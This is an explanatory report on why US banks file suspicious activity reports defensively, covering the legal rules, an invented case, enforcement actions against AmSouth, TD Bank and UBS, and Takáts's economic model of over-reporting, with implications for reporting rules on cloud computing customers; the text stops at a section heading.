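# Defensive overfiling of suspicious activity reports and what it implies for cloud compute reporting

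## What a suspicious activity report is and how a bank decides to file one

A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a confidential report that a US financial institution must send to the government when it suspects that a transaction involves crime. The requirement comes from the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), a 1970 law since amended several times. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the act, stores the reports and lets investigators search them. A bank can face penalties for failing to file but rarely faces them for filing needlessly, and for more than twenty years officials and bankers have complained that many SARs serve mainly to protect the bank that sent them. The extent to which they are right now matters outside finance, because governments have been considering whether companies that rent out computing for artificial intelligence should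 also report on their customers.

### Who must report, and at what amount

The system mainly targets money laundering, which means moving the proceeds of crime through banks and other firms until they look lawful. The BSA makes the firms responsible for noticing it because they see the transactions and the police mostly do not. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025* puts the number of registered institutions and other filers, across all types of BSA report, at about 335,000. SAR filers include banks, credit unions, casinos, securities firms, insurers, lenders and money services businesses, such as firms that transmit money or sell money orders. Banks and other deposit-takers file somewhat more than half of all SARs.

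Banks must report suspicious transactions from $5,000, counting related transactions together. *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, in the government's online code of regulations (the eCFR), gives a bank 30 calendar days to file a SAR after it detects facts that may justify one, or up to 60 if it has no suspect on the day of detection and needs time to look for one. The eCFR's *Reports by money services businesses of suspicious transactions* requires those businesses to report from $2,000, and always within 30 days. The threshold rises to $5,000 when a company that issues money orders or traveller's cheques identifies suspicious transactions only by reviewing its clearance records. Banks' own regulators impose further duties, including reporting crime by insiders at any amount.

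Two bills in Congress would raise certain SAR thresholds, including the $5,000 one, to $10,000 or more and adjust them for inflation every five years (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). By March 2026, a committee had sent the House version, the *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), to the full House with an amendment.

### What the law means by suspicion

Above the dollar threshold, a bank must file if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of three things. The first is that the transaction involves money from crime or is meant to disguise such money. The second is that the transaction was designed to evade the BSA. The third is that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

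The wording sets a low bar for filing. A bank could in principle deny having known or suspected anything, since knowledge and suspicion are states of mind. But "reason to suspect" removes that defense. A bank can break the rule if the facts in front of it should have aroused suspicion, even if no employee was suspicious. The ground about unexplained transactions goes further, since it applies when the bank can't find an innocent explanation, even if it has no theory of the crime. The rule also sets no probability threshold, so a compliance officer who puts the odds of wrongdoing at one in three, or one in fifty, has no official number to compare them with.

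### One case, from alert to search

The following case is invented, but its steps follow the FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, a chapter of the manual that federal bank examiners use. (The FFIEC, or Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, is the body through which the bank regulators agree on common standards.)

The customer is a landscaping company with one owner and four employees. When the company opened its account, the bank ran know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and what risk the customer poses. For an individual, the bank must collect at least a name, a date of birth, an address and an identification number. For a company, the bank also collects these details for anyone who owns a quarter or more of the business and for a person who runs it, according to *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a study by GAO, the audit office of Congress. The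 bank then records the activity it expects in the account, which for the landscaper was cheques from homeowners and about $6,000 a month in cash.

In late February the owner deposits cash on five days, at three branches. Each deposit is between $8,400 and $9,700, and together they total $45,600. He then wires $41,000 to a machinery dealer abroad. The bank's monitoring software has a rule for repeated cash deposits a little under $10,000, and on 3 March it produces an alert, which staff review before anyone decides whether to file a report.

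Under the FFIEC manual, the 30 days to file start when a review concludes that the activity is suspicious in the legal sense, not when the software raises an alert, since an inheritance or the sale of a house would trigger the same alert. The review has no fixed time limit but must be completed within a "reasonable period of time". The analyst who picks up this alert reads the KYC file, pulls a year of statements, looks up the dealer and has a branch manager ask the owner about the cash. The owner says he has sold two trucks and is buying an excavator. This is plausible, but he has no bill of sale, and a teller remembers him asking how much he could deposit before "the government form" came out. On 17 March the analyst concludes that the owner split the deposits to avoid a report and recommends filing, which sets the deadline at 16 April.

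The recommendation goes to a compliance officer or, in some banks, a committee. Neither has to establish that a crime took place, since law enforcement investigates crimes. The FFIEC manual describes the decision as "an inherently subjective judgment" and directs examiners to focus more on the bank's process than on its individual choices. In principle, examiners should not criticize a bank that followed its own procedures and decided not to file, unless the failure to file was significant or came with signs of bad faith.

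The officer agrees with the analyst, who fills in the form. Most of it consists of boxes for the people, the amounts and the type of activity, but a free-text narrative explains the suspicion. Here the narrative would list the five deposits with their dates and branches, compare them with the usual $6,000 a month, give the owner's explanation and the teller's recollection, and name the dealer and the account that received the wire. According to Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, download thousands of SARs a month in large districts and have to sort them quickly. Account numbers and the names of related businesses can therefore determine whether anyone finds a report.

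The bank files electronically on 9 April and keeps a copy and the supporting documents for five years. It does not have to close the account. An agency can ask the bank to keep the account open so that the agency can monitor it, and the bank should get that request in writing.

In November a federal agent investigating the machinery dealer enters its name in FinCEN's search tool and finds the landscaper's SAR. In fiscal 2025, 464 federal, state and local agencies had access to the tool. The agent asks the bank for the documents behind the SAR, which she can do without a subpoena, and learns of a payment she hadn't known about. If the case reaches court, the SAR probably won't be mentioned. Officials told GAO that prosecutors may work from bank records without learning that a SAR led an investigator to them.

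### Secrecy and the safe harbour

The landscaper will not find out either, because the bank and its employees may not tell him that it has filed a SAR or disclose anything that would reveal that one exists. They may still ask him where his cash came from. If a private litigant subpoenas a SAR, the bank must refuse and notify FinCEN. The bank also cannot tell a customer that it has not filed a SAR. The underlying facts, such as the deposits and the wire, are not secret in the same way.

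A federal safe harbour statute, quoted in the FFIEC manual, shields a bank and its staff from liability to any person, under federal law, state law or contract, for filing a report or for not telling the customer about it. The protection also covers reports the bank had no duty to file, including those on sums below the threshold.

Both rules have good reasons. A suspect who learns of a report can move his money, and a bank that feared lawsuits would hesitate to report customers who could afford to sue. But together the rules leave a customer who is reported by mistake with almost no way to hold the bank responsible, because he usually does not know about the report and could not recover damages if he did. The safe harbour does not protect a bank from government action when it decides not to file.

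### Suspicion triggers and objective triggers

The landscaper seems to have been avoiding a currency transaction report (CTR). A bank must file one when a customer deposits, withdraws or exchanges more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not anything looks wrong. The bank must add together smaller transactions made on the same day if it knows they are by or for the same person. Banks can exempt some customers, such as listed companies, but otherwise filing requires no judgment, so a CTR on a supermarket's weekend takings does not mean that the bank suspects the supermarket of anything.

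The CTR has an objective trigger, meaning that the duty to report depends on a measurable fact, in this case an amount of cash. The SAR has a suspicion trigger, so the duty depends on the firm's judgment that something is wrong. The SAR's $5,000 threshold only limits which transactions that judgment applies to. An examiner can check a bank's CTRs against its cash records and get a clear answer, but to check its SARs, the examiner has to redo the judgment, usually with hindsight.

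FinCEN calculated, according to GAO, that if both dollar thresholds had been twice as high in 2018, banks would have filed 65 per cent fewer currency transaction reports (CTRs) but only 21 per cent fewer suspicious activity reports (SARs). Part of the gap must come from differences in transaction size, but raising the threshold is still a much less effective way to reduce SARs than CTRs.

People can see where an objective trigger is set and stay below it. Splitting up cash to do so is called structuring, and it is itself a ground for a SAR. Banks have therefore tended to treat any cash near the CTR's $10,000 threshold as reportable. In October 2025, FinCEN and the bank regulators published guidance that amounts near the threshold are not enough by themselves, according to *FinCEN Issues Frequently Asked Questions to Clarify SAR Requirements*, a summary by America's Credit Unions for its members.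 The bank also needs some reason to think that the customer meant to evade the report. In the landscaper's case, the teller's recollection provides that reason.

### Defensive filing and low-value reports

The case is harder without the teller's recollection. The deposits still look odd, but the story about the trucks might be true. If the compliance officer believes the owner and thinks a crime is unlikely, but files anyway because an examiner might later ask why she didn't, she is filing defensively. Defensive filing means filing a report mainly to protect the filer from penalty or criticism, without real suspicion.

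The term has been in official use since at least 2004, when FinCEN's director, William Fox, told a conference of bankers and lawyers that the practice had become one of the most significant problems in carrying out the act (*Remarks of William J. Fox*, 2004). He applied the term to any SAR on a transaction that "really is not suspicious" and attributed the practice to banks' fear of looking soft on money laundering. *Defensive STR or SAR Filings* (2021), from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), instead calls a filing defensive when the institution does not truly consider the activity suspicious and reports it to reduce the risk of a penalty, even if some aspect of the transaction could raise suspicion. A careful reader could identify a defensive SAR under Fox's definition from the facts in it, but under the CBUAE's, two banks could file identical reports and only one would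 be defensive, because only the other bank truly suspected the activity. The CBUAE's definition makes the practice harder to measure, but it is the one that fits a question about incentives.

The definition also separates motive from value. A low-value report is one that gives investigators nothing they can use, whatever the filer's motive. An analyst may sincerely suspect the landscaper and still file a useless report, because the trucks and the excavator were real. Or the officer who believed him may file only to be safe, and in November the agent finds the link to the dealer in her report. Defensive reports are presumably low-value more often than sincere ones, since the filer saw little reason for suspicion, but that needs to be tested and isn't part of the definition.

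People who complain about SARs often confuse reports of little value with reports filed out of fear. The Treasury official John Hurley was talking about value when he warned against "overwhelming the system with noise" in the announcement of the October 2025 guidance by FinCEN (2025). Fox had been talking mostly about fear. The CBUAE guidance describes some institutions that reported customers for failing to supply documents, then produced those documents when the authorities followed up, which in some instances removed the suspicion. Either fear of a penalty or an overworked compliance desk would explain such reports.

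### Why anyone would want similar reports about computing

Cloud providers rent out computers that they own and run. AI customers mainly rent time on specialised chips, which providers keep by the thousand in data centres and customers reach over the internet, often from another country. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of these chips working together for weeks or months, and most organisations that want that much computing have to rent at least some of it. Governments have two main reasons to want to know who the largest renters are. A buyer shut out by a country's export restrictions on advanced chips may rent the same chips in a data centre abroad. And a very large training run is one of the few outward signs that someone is building a model powerful enough to help with, say, cyberattacks or weapons. Providers already meter usage for billing, so they can tell how many chips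 an account is using and for how long. They may know far less about who is behind the account, which is what KYC checks are for, or about what the chips are computing. A reporting rule could therefore have an objective trigger, such as an amount of computing, or a suspicion trigger that leaves the provider to judge which customers look suspicious.

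## Why banks file when in doubt

A report on the landscaper takes some staff time and sits in a database if he is honest, but if the compliance officer closes the case and he turns out to be laundering money, an examiner or a prosecutor may ask her why. In *Testimony of Greg Baer* (2018), Baer told a Senate committee that no regulator appeared ever to have punished a bank for filing spurious SARs. He ran an association owned by 25 large banks, which had an interest in complaining, but officials have not contradicted him on this point. In American Banker's *No Clear Answer to Problem of Defensive SARs*, Fox, then FinCEN's director, called defensive filing "as big a failure as not filing in many respects", but the penalties of that period all punished banks for doing too little.

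### What the law can charge for a missed report

FinCEN can fine a firm for a missed SAR and for a deficient anti-money-laundering programme, meaning the staff, software, training and audits the firm must maintain to notice suspicious activity. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), which settled a case against a brokerage arm of the Swiss bank UBS, gives the current maximums. A missed report can cost $71,545 or the amount of the transaction, whichever is greater, but never more than $286,184. The maximum for failing to report the landscaper's $41,000 wire would be $71,545. A deficient programme can cost $71,545 for each day it remains deficient, or about $26 million a year.

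Both kinds of fine require a wilful violation, but in civil cases recklessness or deliberate blindness counts as wilful. It would be hard to call an officer reckless if she looked into the landscaper, believed him and wrote down her reasons. Under the law as written, one honest mistake therefore carries a small and unlikely fine. The large fines that frighten banks come from a different kind of case, although this becomes clear only after some reading.

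### AmSouth, TD Bank and UBS

Officials began to warn of defensive filing after a case against AmSouth, an Alabama bank with assets of about $46 billion. Louis Hamric, a lawyer, issued promissory notes at very high interest, and Victor Nance, an investment adviser, persuaded more than 40 of his clients, many of them retired, to buy them. AmSouth held the notes in custody accounts for a fee. Employees at several branches warned managers that the accounts looked like part of a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money, but the bank filed a SAR two years late. The two men defaulted in 2002, owing $15 million to about 50 investors, according to American Banker's *AmSouth Paying $50M in BSA Case*.

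AmSouth settled in October 2004. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, it forfeited $40 million, and prosecutors agreed to drop a single criminal charge of failing to file timely, complete and accurate SARs if the bank complied with the agreement for a year. FinCEN and the Federal Reserve Board (2004) added a joint civil penalty of $10 million.

FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2004) found deficiencies in three of the four required parts of AmSouth's programme, namely internal controls, training and audits. Some staff believed that they had to report a crime only if the bank itself lost money. When a city official stole about $450,000 through forged endorsements on city cheques and confessed in a suicide note, AmSouth filed no report because the suspect was dead. The legal department had no system for telling the compliance staff about subpoenas.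 Although the whole programme had failed, the criminal charge, which accounted for four-fifths of what AmSouth paid, was for missing, late and inaccurate reports, and the prosecutors' account focused on one fraud. A banker could easily conclude that overlooking one customer had cost AmSouth $50 million.

Fox thought many had concluded just that. Thirteen days after the settlement, he complained that the industry tended to hear only the bank's name, the size of the fine and a vague account of the offence. He also criticised what he saw as a trend towards prosecuting conduct that civil penalties were meant to govern. By the following May, *Statement of William J. Fox, Director* (Fox, 2005) reported, institutions of every size were saying they "would rather file than face potential criticism after the fact", and FinCEN expected filings to rise by more than 37 per cent that year. The surge was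 smaller than officials had feared. Monthly filings reached a record 52,414 in March 2006, but American Banker's *Defying Forecasts, SAR Filings Didn't Spike* quoted a FinCEN spokesman who hoped the problem had gone away.

TD Bank's case is much larger and much less ambiguous. In October 2024 the bank, then the tenth largest in the United States, agreed to pay four federal agencies $3.1 billion, including more than $1.8 billion to settle a criminal case, according to ABA Banking Journal's *TD Bank agrees to pay $3.1 billion to resolve AML allegations* (2024). IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) reports that the bank left 92 per cent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, outside automatic monitoring for more than six years. Managers held the compliance budget flat while the business grew, and they added no new monitoring rules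 from 2014 until late 2022. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts, and one of them gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. FinCEN found that TD had failed to file SARs on thousands of transactions worth about $1.5 billion. The bank was not looking at most of those transactions, so the failure to report them did not come from staff weighing them up and wrongly giving customers the benefit of the doubt.

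In August 2026 FinCEN imposed a $125 million penalty on the brokerage UBS Financial Services for breaking a promise to fix its monitoring of foreign-currency wires. The firm had settled with FinCEN for $14.5 million over poor monitoring in 2018 and said that a new system would be running by mid-2019. The system started in March 2021 but missed some wires because staff had connected it to an incomplete data feed, and others because a payments team had changed a label from "FX RECEIVED" to "FX RCVD". In all, the firm failed to monitor properly more than 61,500 wires worth over $10.5 billion. FinCEN credited $48 million of the penalty for payments to other regulators and let the firm avoid paying up to $15 million by spending it on reviewing and improving its programme. FinCEN counted hundreds of suspicious transactions that the firm had reported late. Finance Magnates' *UBS Faces $125 Million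 FinCEN Penalty in Four-Regulator AML Case* reports that the securities regulator, the SEC, counted thousands, worth about $250 million.

All three penalties punished failed programmes, and two of the firms had been in trouble before. TD's earlier penalty, in 2013, was closer to what compliance officers fear because it concerned SARs the bank had not filed on one Ponzi scheme. Even there, FinCEN blamed poor training. *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that recent enforcement is still concentrated on wilful misconduct and repeat offenders. A bank that monitors its accounts and occasionally closes a case wrongly has little in common with any of these firms.

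The fear still has some basis. Regulators prove that a programme has failed partly by listing reports that the firm should have filed, as FinCEN did with AmSouth's dead official. An officer who closes a case without filing cannot know whether someone will later treat it as an isolated error or add it to such a list, and filing ensures that it won't be listed.

### Examiners and old cases

Banks deal with examiners more regularly than with prosecutors. The examiners' manual tells them to focus on the bank's process, but they test that process by choosing accounts and reviewing how the bank handled them. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* has them base the sample partly on earlier findings and known weaknesses, so a bank that has already been criticized can expect a closer look.

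Baer attributed examiners' behavior to their incentives. They have no part in the investigations that a bank's reports assist and get no credit when one succeeds, but they take the blame if a corrupt official turns out to have been a customer. Asking for more alerts and more SARs is therefore the safest choice for them. If a rule that flags wires above $1,000 produces few alerts, he said, an examiner may tell the bank to lower the threshold to $250 or even zero. The bank regulators say that they have no quotas, but Fox had heard too many stories of examiners comparing a bank's SAR count with those of similar-sized banks to dismiss them. Both men were passing on what banks had told them, and neither offered a count. But Baer lobbied for banks and Fox headed the bureau that fines them, so they had little reason to tell the same story unless it was at least partly true.

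Banks have some reason not to overfile. Adams & Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, a law firm's interview with a senior tax investigator, also attributes defensive filing mainly to fear of examiners, but it adds that a sudden rush of weak SARs after an enforcement action can itself suggest poor controls. An examiner might therefore mark a bank down for overfiling, though that threat is mild compared with a nine-figure penalty.

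Closing a case does not end the risk either, because a regulator can reopen it years later. In 2020, UBS discovered that a spreadsheet error had kept hundreds of wires from producing alerts. It reviewed them and filed no SARs. In its order, FinCEN singled out four customers from that review and faulted the work on each. One was a Venezuelan financial institution whose case the investigator closed without learning who had sent certain wires. Another was a Mexican customer involved in an alleged fraud, who was later kidnapped and murdered. FinCEN complained that the investigators had done little real analysis, and it may well have been right. But if UBS had filed SARs with the same thin analysis, FinCEN probably would not have cited them in the order.

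After a failure, a settlement may also require a "lookback", in which an outside consultant searches old transactions for missed SARs. TD and UBS both agreed to one. UBS must file any SAR that the consultant or FinCEN recommends. The consultant is in much the same position as the compliance officer, since overlooking a launderer would be embarrassing and one more recommendation does the consultant no harm. The reports also arrive late. In August 2024, UBS filed one on $57 million that a customer had moved between 2018 and 2022, although Mexico had already issued a warrant for his arrest in 2021.

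### The compliance officer's own position

FinCEN can fine individuals as well as firms, and a compliance officer has more to fear from a missed report than the shareholders do. AmSouth, TD and UBS paid fines under their settlements, but no compliance officer did. However, AmSouth's agreement shielded its employees from prosecution only if the bank kept to the terms for a year.

Losing the job is the more likely harm to a compliance officer. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes at length how TD's head of compliance failed to press for staff or pass on bad news, and says that the bank removed this person in May 2023. TD also had to accept a review of which employees had been involved in the failures or had not reported them to superiors. Nothing in these documents suggests that an officer has suffered for approving too many SARs.

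### Why the cost of filing does not hold banks back

The time it takes to prepare a SAR might discourage banks from filing pointless ones, but how much time it takes is in dispute. FinCEN estimated 1.98 hours per report in 2024. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed banks and got an average of 21.41 hours, which it and four other trade groups cited in a joint letter to FinCEN (SIFMA's *Joint Trades to FinCEN* (2024)). The banks counted the investigation, the supporting documents, a second review and the approvals. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*, FinCEN left out the work of reviewing alerts and turning them into cases, and did not show how it reached its number. The Bank Policy Institute has a reason to prefer a high figure because it wants lighter rules, but its list of steps is closer to what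 happened in the landscaper's case.

Even 21.41 hours of work, the higher figure, costs little compared with the penalties. If we assume staff time costs $100 an hour, the work costs about $2,100, or 3 per cent of the maximum fine for one missed report on a small transaction.

More important, most of those hours are gone before anyone decides. The analyst has to read the file, pull the statements and question the branch manager in order to find out whether the landscaper is suspicious at all. Closing the case at that point saves only the writing, checking and submitting of the report, and the bank then has to explain itself on paper instead. The examiners' manual, as quoted in CLA's *AML Software and SAR Decision Making*, tells banks to record "the specific reason for filing or not filing a SAR". One of FinCEN's complaints about AmSouth was that its auditors had never checked whether closed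 alerts carried adequate notes of the reasons. (On this point the FFIEC now refers examiners to newer guidance, including that of October 2025.)

A note explaining why nothing was wrong can be harder to write than a SAR, which needs to set out what looked odd, because the note has to satisfy a sceptical reader who may by then know what happened. Baer's impression was that banks probably spent more time documenting decisions not to file than following up the SARs they did file, but he gave no measurements. He did cite Bank of America, where a little under half of more than 800 full-time compliance staff worked on policies, quality checks, documentation and examinations, and the rest on finding suspicious customers.

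### Customers who lose their accounts

A SAR does create one later expense, because the bank has to keep monitoring the customer. Doeren Mayhew's *Suspicious Activity Governance*, from a firm that tests banks' compliance programmes, lists missing evidence of monitoring after a SAR as a recurring criticism in examination reports. Suppose the landscaper keeps depositing cash. Under guidance dating from 2000, banks have typically filed a follow-up SAR about every 90 days while the activity continues. Each one takes more staff time and adds to the record showing that the bank knew about a risk and kept the customer. If the account earns little, closing it costs the bank less than keeping it.

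The law does not require this. Fox told Congress in 2005 that banks had been dropping whole categories of customer, including embassies, some foreign banks and money services businesses, and that many of these decisions seemed to come from misunderstanding the rules or overestimating the risk. Baer, describing the same problem from the banks' side, said a bank could prepare a lengthy report on a customer and still be criticized for not documenting further why it had kept the account.

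According to Morrison Foerster, regulators clarified in September 2026 that a bank may tell a customer that an account closure could be related to suspected fraud. The SARs themselves stay secret. An honest customer can therefore lose his account after a series of reports that bank staff did not believe.

### Reasons to report too little

A bank loses little by closing an account only if the customer brings in little money. American Banker's *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships*, a 2026 opinion article, argues that banks filed repeated SARs to show regulators that they knew of a risk while they kept the client. It predicts that ordinary retail customers will lose their accounts first, whereas large banks kept Jeffrey Epstein for years despite well-known warning signs, reportedly because of the profits they expected. The article gives no figures on closures, but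 the enforcement cases support the commercial motive. To gather assets, UBS opened accounts for very rich Russians and people close to them, and FinCEN found that the bank had discounted the risks. TD went further and told branches to stop sending internal reports about certain suspicious customers.

In a self-assessment, TD's head of compliance listed running the programme within a flat budget as an accomplishment. A compliance officer whom the bank rewards for this has good reason not to look for more suspicious activity. A bank can therefore have a financial incentive to report too little, especially when the customer is profitable or better monitoring would be expensive.

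This pressure and the fear of penalties can operate in the same bank because they mostly affect different stages of the work. A bank saves the most by not monitoring transactions at all, as TD did with cheques and most electronic transfers, because staff don't have to decide whether to report a transaction that never triggers an alert. Once an alert reaches an analyst, there is a record that the bank knew something, so filing becomes the safe choice. A bank could therefore miss large crimes in the business it doesn't monitor and still send FinCEN many doubtful reports about the landscapers whose transactions it does monitor.

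## How more reports can carry less information

A short formula describes the choice the compliance officer faces over the landscaper. Filing costs the bank an amount c more than closing the case. If the customer is a criminal and the bank hasn't reported him, the authorities find out with probability q and fine the bank F. When the officer puts the probability of crime at p, closing the case exposes the bank to an expected fine of p × q × F. A bank that only wants to keep its costs down files when that exceeds c, which happens when p is greater than

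p* = c / (q × F)

This p* is the bank's filing threshold, the probability of wrongdoing above which it reports.

Suppose c is $1,000 and q is 0.1, so that one missed crime in ten comes to light. A fine of $100,000 gives a threshold of 10 per cent, and a fine of $10 million gives 0.1 per cent. An officer who thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the landscaper is laundering money closes the case under the smaller fine and files a report under the larger one, even though her opinion of him is the same.

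Only the product of q and F matters, so a 1 per cent chance of a $100 million fine has the same effect as a 10 per cent chance of a $10 million fine. If the fine were $71,545, the statutory maximum for failing to report the landscaper's wire, the threshold would be 14 per cent. An officer who fears that one overlooked customer could contribute to a programme penalty has a far larger F in mind, but a smaller q, because such penalties are rare.

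The right value for c is harder to pin down, because we have to subtract the time a bank would otherwise spend documenting a decision not to file. FinCEN put that at 25 minutes, according to the law firm Sidley (2020). At FinCEN's estimate of 1.98 hours per SAR and a staff cost of $100 an hour, c is only about $156, and the $100,000 fine gives a threshold of 1.6 per cent. If documenting a decision not to file takes longer than writing the report, c is negative and the bank should file on every case it investigates, whatever the fine.

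The formula that explains overfiling on landscapers also explains why a bank may not report a profitable customer. If the bank expects a report to end a relationship worth $50,000, its c is about $51,000. With a $100,000 fine, the threshold is then above 100 per cent, so the bank never files. The formula has no term for how useful a report would be to an investigator, so a bank that follows it will file the reports investigators need only if whoever set the fine took that usefulness into account.

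### An invented example

In an invented example, banks' monitoring systems produce 100,000 alerts in one year, of which 500 concern crime. The banks file 1,000 reports if they use a strict threshold and 20,000 if they use a loose one. Precision is the share of reports that concern real wrongdoing.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Crimes among them | 300 | 450 |
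| Precision | 30% | 2.25% |
| Crimes nobody reports | 200 | 50 |
| Crimes found in 1,000 random investigations | 300 | about 22 |

The agency that receives the reports has enough staff to investigate 1,000 of them, which it chooses at random. With the strict threshold, it investigates every report and finds 300 crimes. With the loose threshold, it investigates one report in twenty and finds about 22. It would have to investigate more than 13,000 reports to find 300.

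Under the loose threshold, the banks report 150 more crimes to the agency, but they file 19,000 more reports to do so. At $1,000 a report, the extra filing costs them $19 million, or about $127,000 for each additional crime reported. Each bank is still acting sensibly given the fine it faces. The extra reports have on average a 0.8 per cent chance of concerning a crime, which is too low to justify filing under the $100,000 fine but high enough under the $10 million one.

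Real banks seem to file at a rate between the example's 1 and 20 per cent. A 2018 Bank Policy Institute survey, cited in *Dirty Money* (Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, 2022), found that banks reported about 4 per cent of their alerts. The result does not show how many of those reports concerned crime.

### Takáts's model of "crying wolf"

The example treats the two thresholds and the agency's staff as fixed. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, the economist Előd Takáts (2006) instead models a bank that chooses what to file and a government that chooses how hard to investigate, each taking account of the other. He describes this as the first formal analysis of how governments enforce money-laundering law. He named the problem after the fable of the boy whose false alarms taught people to ignore him.

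The model has a bank, a government and a single money transfer, which is laundering with probability a. The bank can pay m to monitor the transfer. If it does, it gets a high or low signal, which is right with probability s. Because s is between a half and one, the signal is useful but not conclusive. The bank then decides whether to file a report, at cost c. It can't file without monitoring.

The government never sees the signal, because Takáts assumes that a short report cannot convey everything the bank's staff know and that nobody can reconstruct the signal later. The government knows only whether the bank filed, and uses that to choose an effort e, the probability that it discovers the truth. Effort costs k × e². If the government finds laundering, it prosecutes, which prevents harm worth v. It also fines the bank F if the bank had not reported the transfer. It never fines a bank for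 reporting an innocent customer.

The probability of laundering after a high signal (H) and after a low signal (L) follows from Bayes' rule:

H = a × s / [a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − s)]

L = a × (1 − s) / [a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × s]

The government does best by matching its effort to the probability of laundering, given what it knows:

e = (probability of laundering) × v / (2k)

Takáts works in symbols, so these numbers are again invented. Suppose one transfer in ten is laundering, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic simple, and the signal is right nine times in ten. The probability of laundering is then 50 per cent after a high signal and 1.2 per cent after a low one. Let v be $1 million, k $312,500, and both c and m $1,000. If the bank files only on high signals, the government investigates reported transfers with an effort of 0.8 and unreported ones with an effort of about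 0.02. If reports carry no information, the government has to investigate every transfer with the same effort of 0.16.

Society does best when the bank monitors and files only on high signals, provided that monitoring is cheap enough to be worth having. The fine has to be high enough to make the bank monitor:

F ≥ (r × c + m) / (a × s × e₀)

Here r is the share of transfers with a high signal, 18 per cent in the example, and e₀ is the effort the government spends on unreported transfers. The top line is what monitoring and reporting cost the bank on average, and the bottom line is how much they reduce its chance of a fine. But the fine also has to be low enough for the bank to leave low-signal transfers alone:

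F ≤ c / (L × e₀)

This is the filing rule again, with L as the probability of crime and e₀ as the chance of discovery. With the invented numbers, the fine must be between about $672,000 and $4.2 million.

| Fine | What the bank does | Prosecutions per 100 laundering transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $82,000 | Does not monitor, files nothing | 16 |
| $672,000 to $4.2 million | Monitors, files on high signals | 72 |
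| Above $4.2 million | Monitors, files on everything | 16 |

When fines are very low, the bank would rather risk a fine than pay for monitoring, so it learns nothing and has nothing to report. When fines are very high, even a 1.2 per cent chance of laundering is above its filing threshold, so it reports every transfer. The government can pick out launderers no better with a report on every transfer than with none, and it prosecutes 16 cases in 100 either way. As fines increase, the information in the reports rises and then falls. Takáts calls this an information Laffer curve, after the curve on which tax revenue rises and then falls as the tax rate goes up.

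Excessive fines are worse than no fines, because the bank spends $2,000 per transfer on monitoring and on reports from which the government learns nothing. With fines between $82,000 and $672,000, the model has no stable outcome in which each side sticks to one strategy. If the government trusts the bank to monitor, it hardly investigates unreported transfers, and the fine is then too weak to keep the bank monitoring.

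The difference between 72 and 16 prosecutions is partly due to higher spending. Informative reports make investigation more worthwhile, so in the example the government spends about four and a half times as much on it. If it spent only as much as it does when reports are uninformative, it would prosecute about 34 cases in 100, still about double the 16 it prosecutes with uninformative reports.

### Lower fines and a fee for filing

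Takáts's simplest remedy is to cut fines when they are above the upper limit. This goes against the economist Gary Becker's well-known 1968 argument that a very large fine is the most efficient deterrent. Takáts replies that banks in this system are honest informants, not criminals, so a very large fine has no crime of theirs to deter but does distort what they report. He also suggests a period free of fines for banks with good reporting records.

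Oddly, the model also implies that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. The government then investigates all transfers harder, including unreported ones, so a bank that doesn't report a suspicious transfer is more likely to be caught. If v rises by 20 per cent in the example, the upper limit on the fine drops from $4.2 million to $3.5 million, and a $4 million fine that used to work now makes the bank report everything. Takáts thinks Congress may have made this mistake after the attacks of September 2001, when the Patriot Act raised fines while investigators were trying harder.

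Sometimes no fine works. The lower limit is below the upper one only if monitoring is not too expensive compared with reporting:

m ≤ c × (1 − a) × (2s − 1) / (1 − s)

In the example, m can be at most 7.2 times c. If monitoring cost $10,000 and reporting $1,000, any fine large enough to make the bank monitor would also make it report everything. Takáts therefore proposes charging banks a fee for each report. Here a fee of about $390 would be just enough, raising the cost of reporting to about $1,390. He justifies the fee on the grounds that each report makes all the others less valuable, and notes that the government could return the money to the industry as a whole without weakening the incentive. He also finds that fees are generally necessary in a version of the model where signals and monitoring effort vary continuously.

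A fee gives banks a reason to look less hard, since a bank that finds nothing pays nothing, but this effect is small in the model. If monitoring again costs $1,000, a $1,000 fee would raise the minimum fine from $672,000 to about $774,000 and double the maximum to $8.4 million, giving the government much more room for error in setting the fine.

Cheaper reporting has the opposite effect, as Takáts warned in 2006. In *More SARs, not better ones* (2026), Butler expects that AI agents that take a case from screening to finished paperwork will let a small team handle dozens of cases a week instead of a handful. Jim Richards, who used to run Wells Fargo's anti-money-laundering programme, told her this would guarantee more SARs but not necessarily better ones. In the example, if AI cut reporting costs to $100 and left monitoring at $1,000, no fine would work. If it cut both to $100, the right range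 for the fine would drop to between $67,000 and $420,000, so the $1 million fine that had worked well would be too high.

A regulator can't calculate the right fine from these formulas, because nobody knows a or s for real banks. Takáts concludes that policymakers who are unsure should lean towards lower fines, since in his model a fine that is too low does less damage than one that is too high. If fines are too low, though, banks could behave like TD Bank, which left most of its transactions unmonitored. His advice also depends on the weakest part of the model, the assumption that a government with too many reports learns nothing from them.

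### Ranking, searching and combining reports

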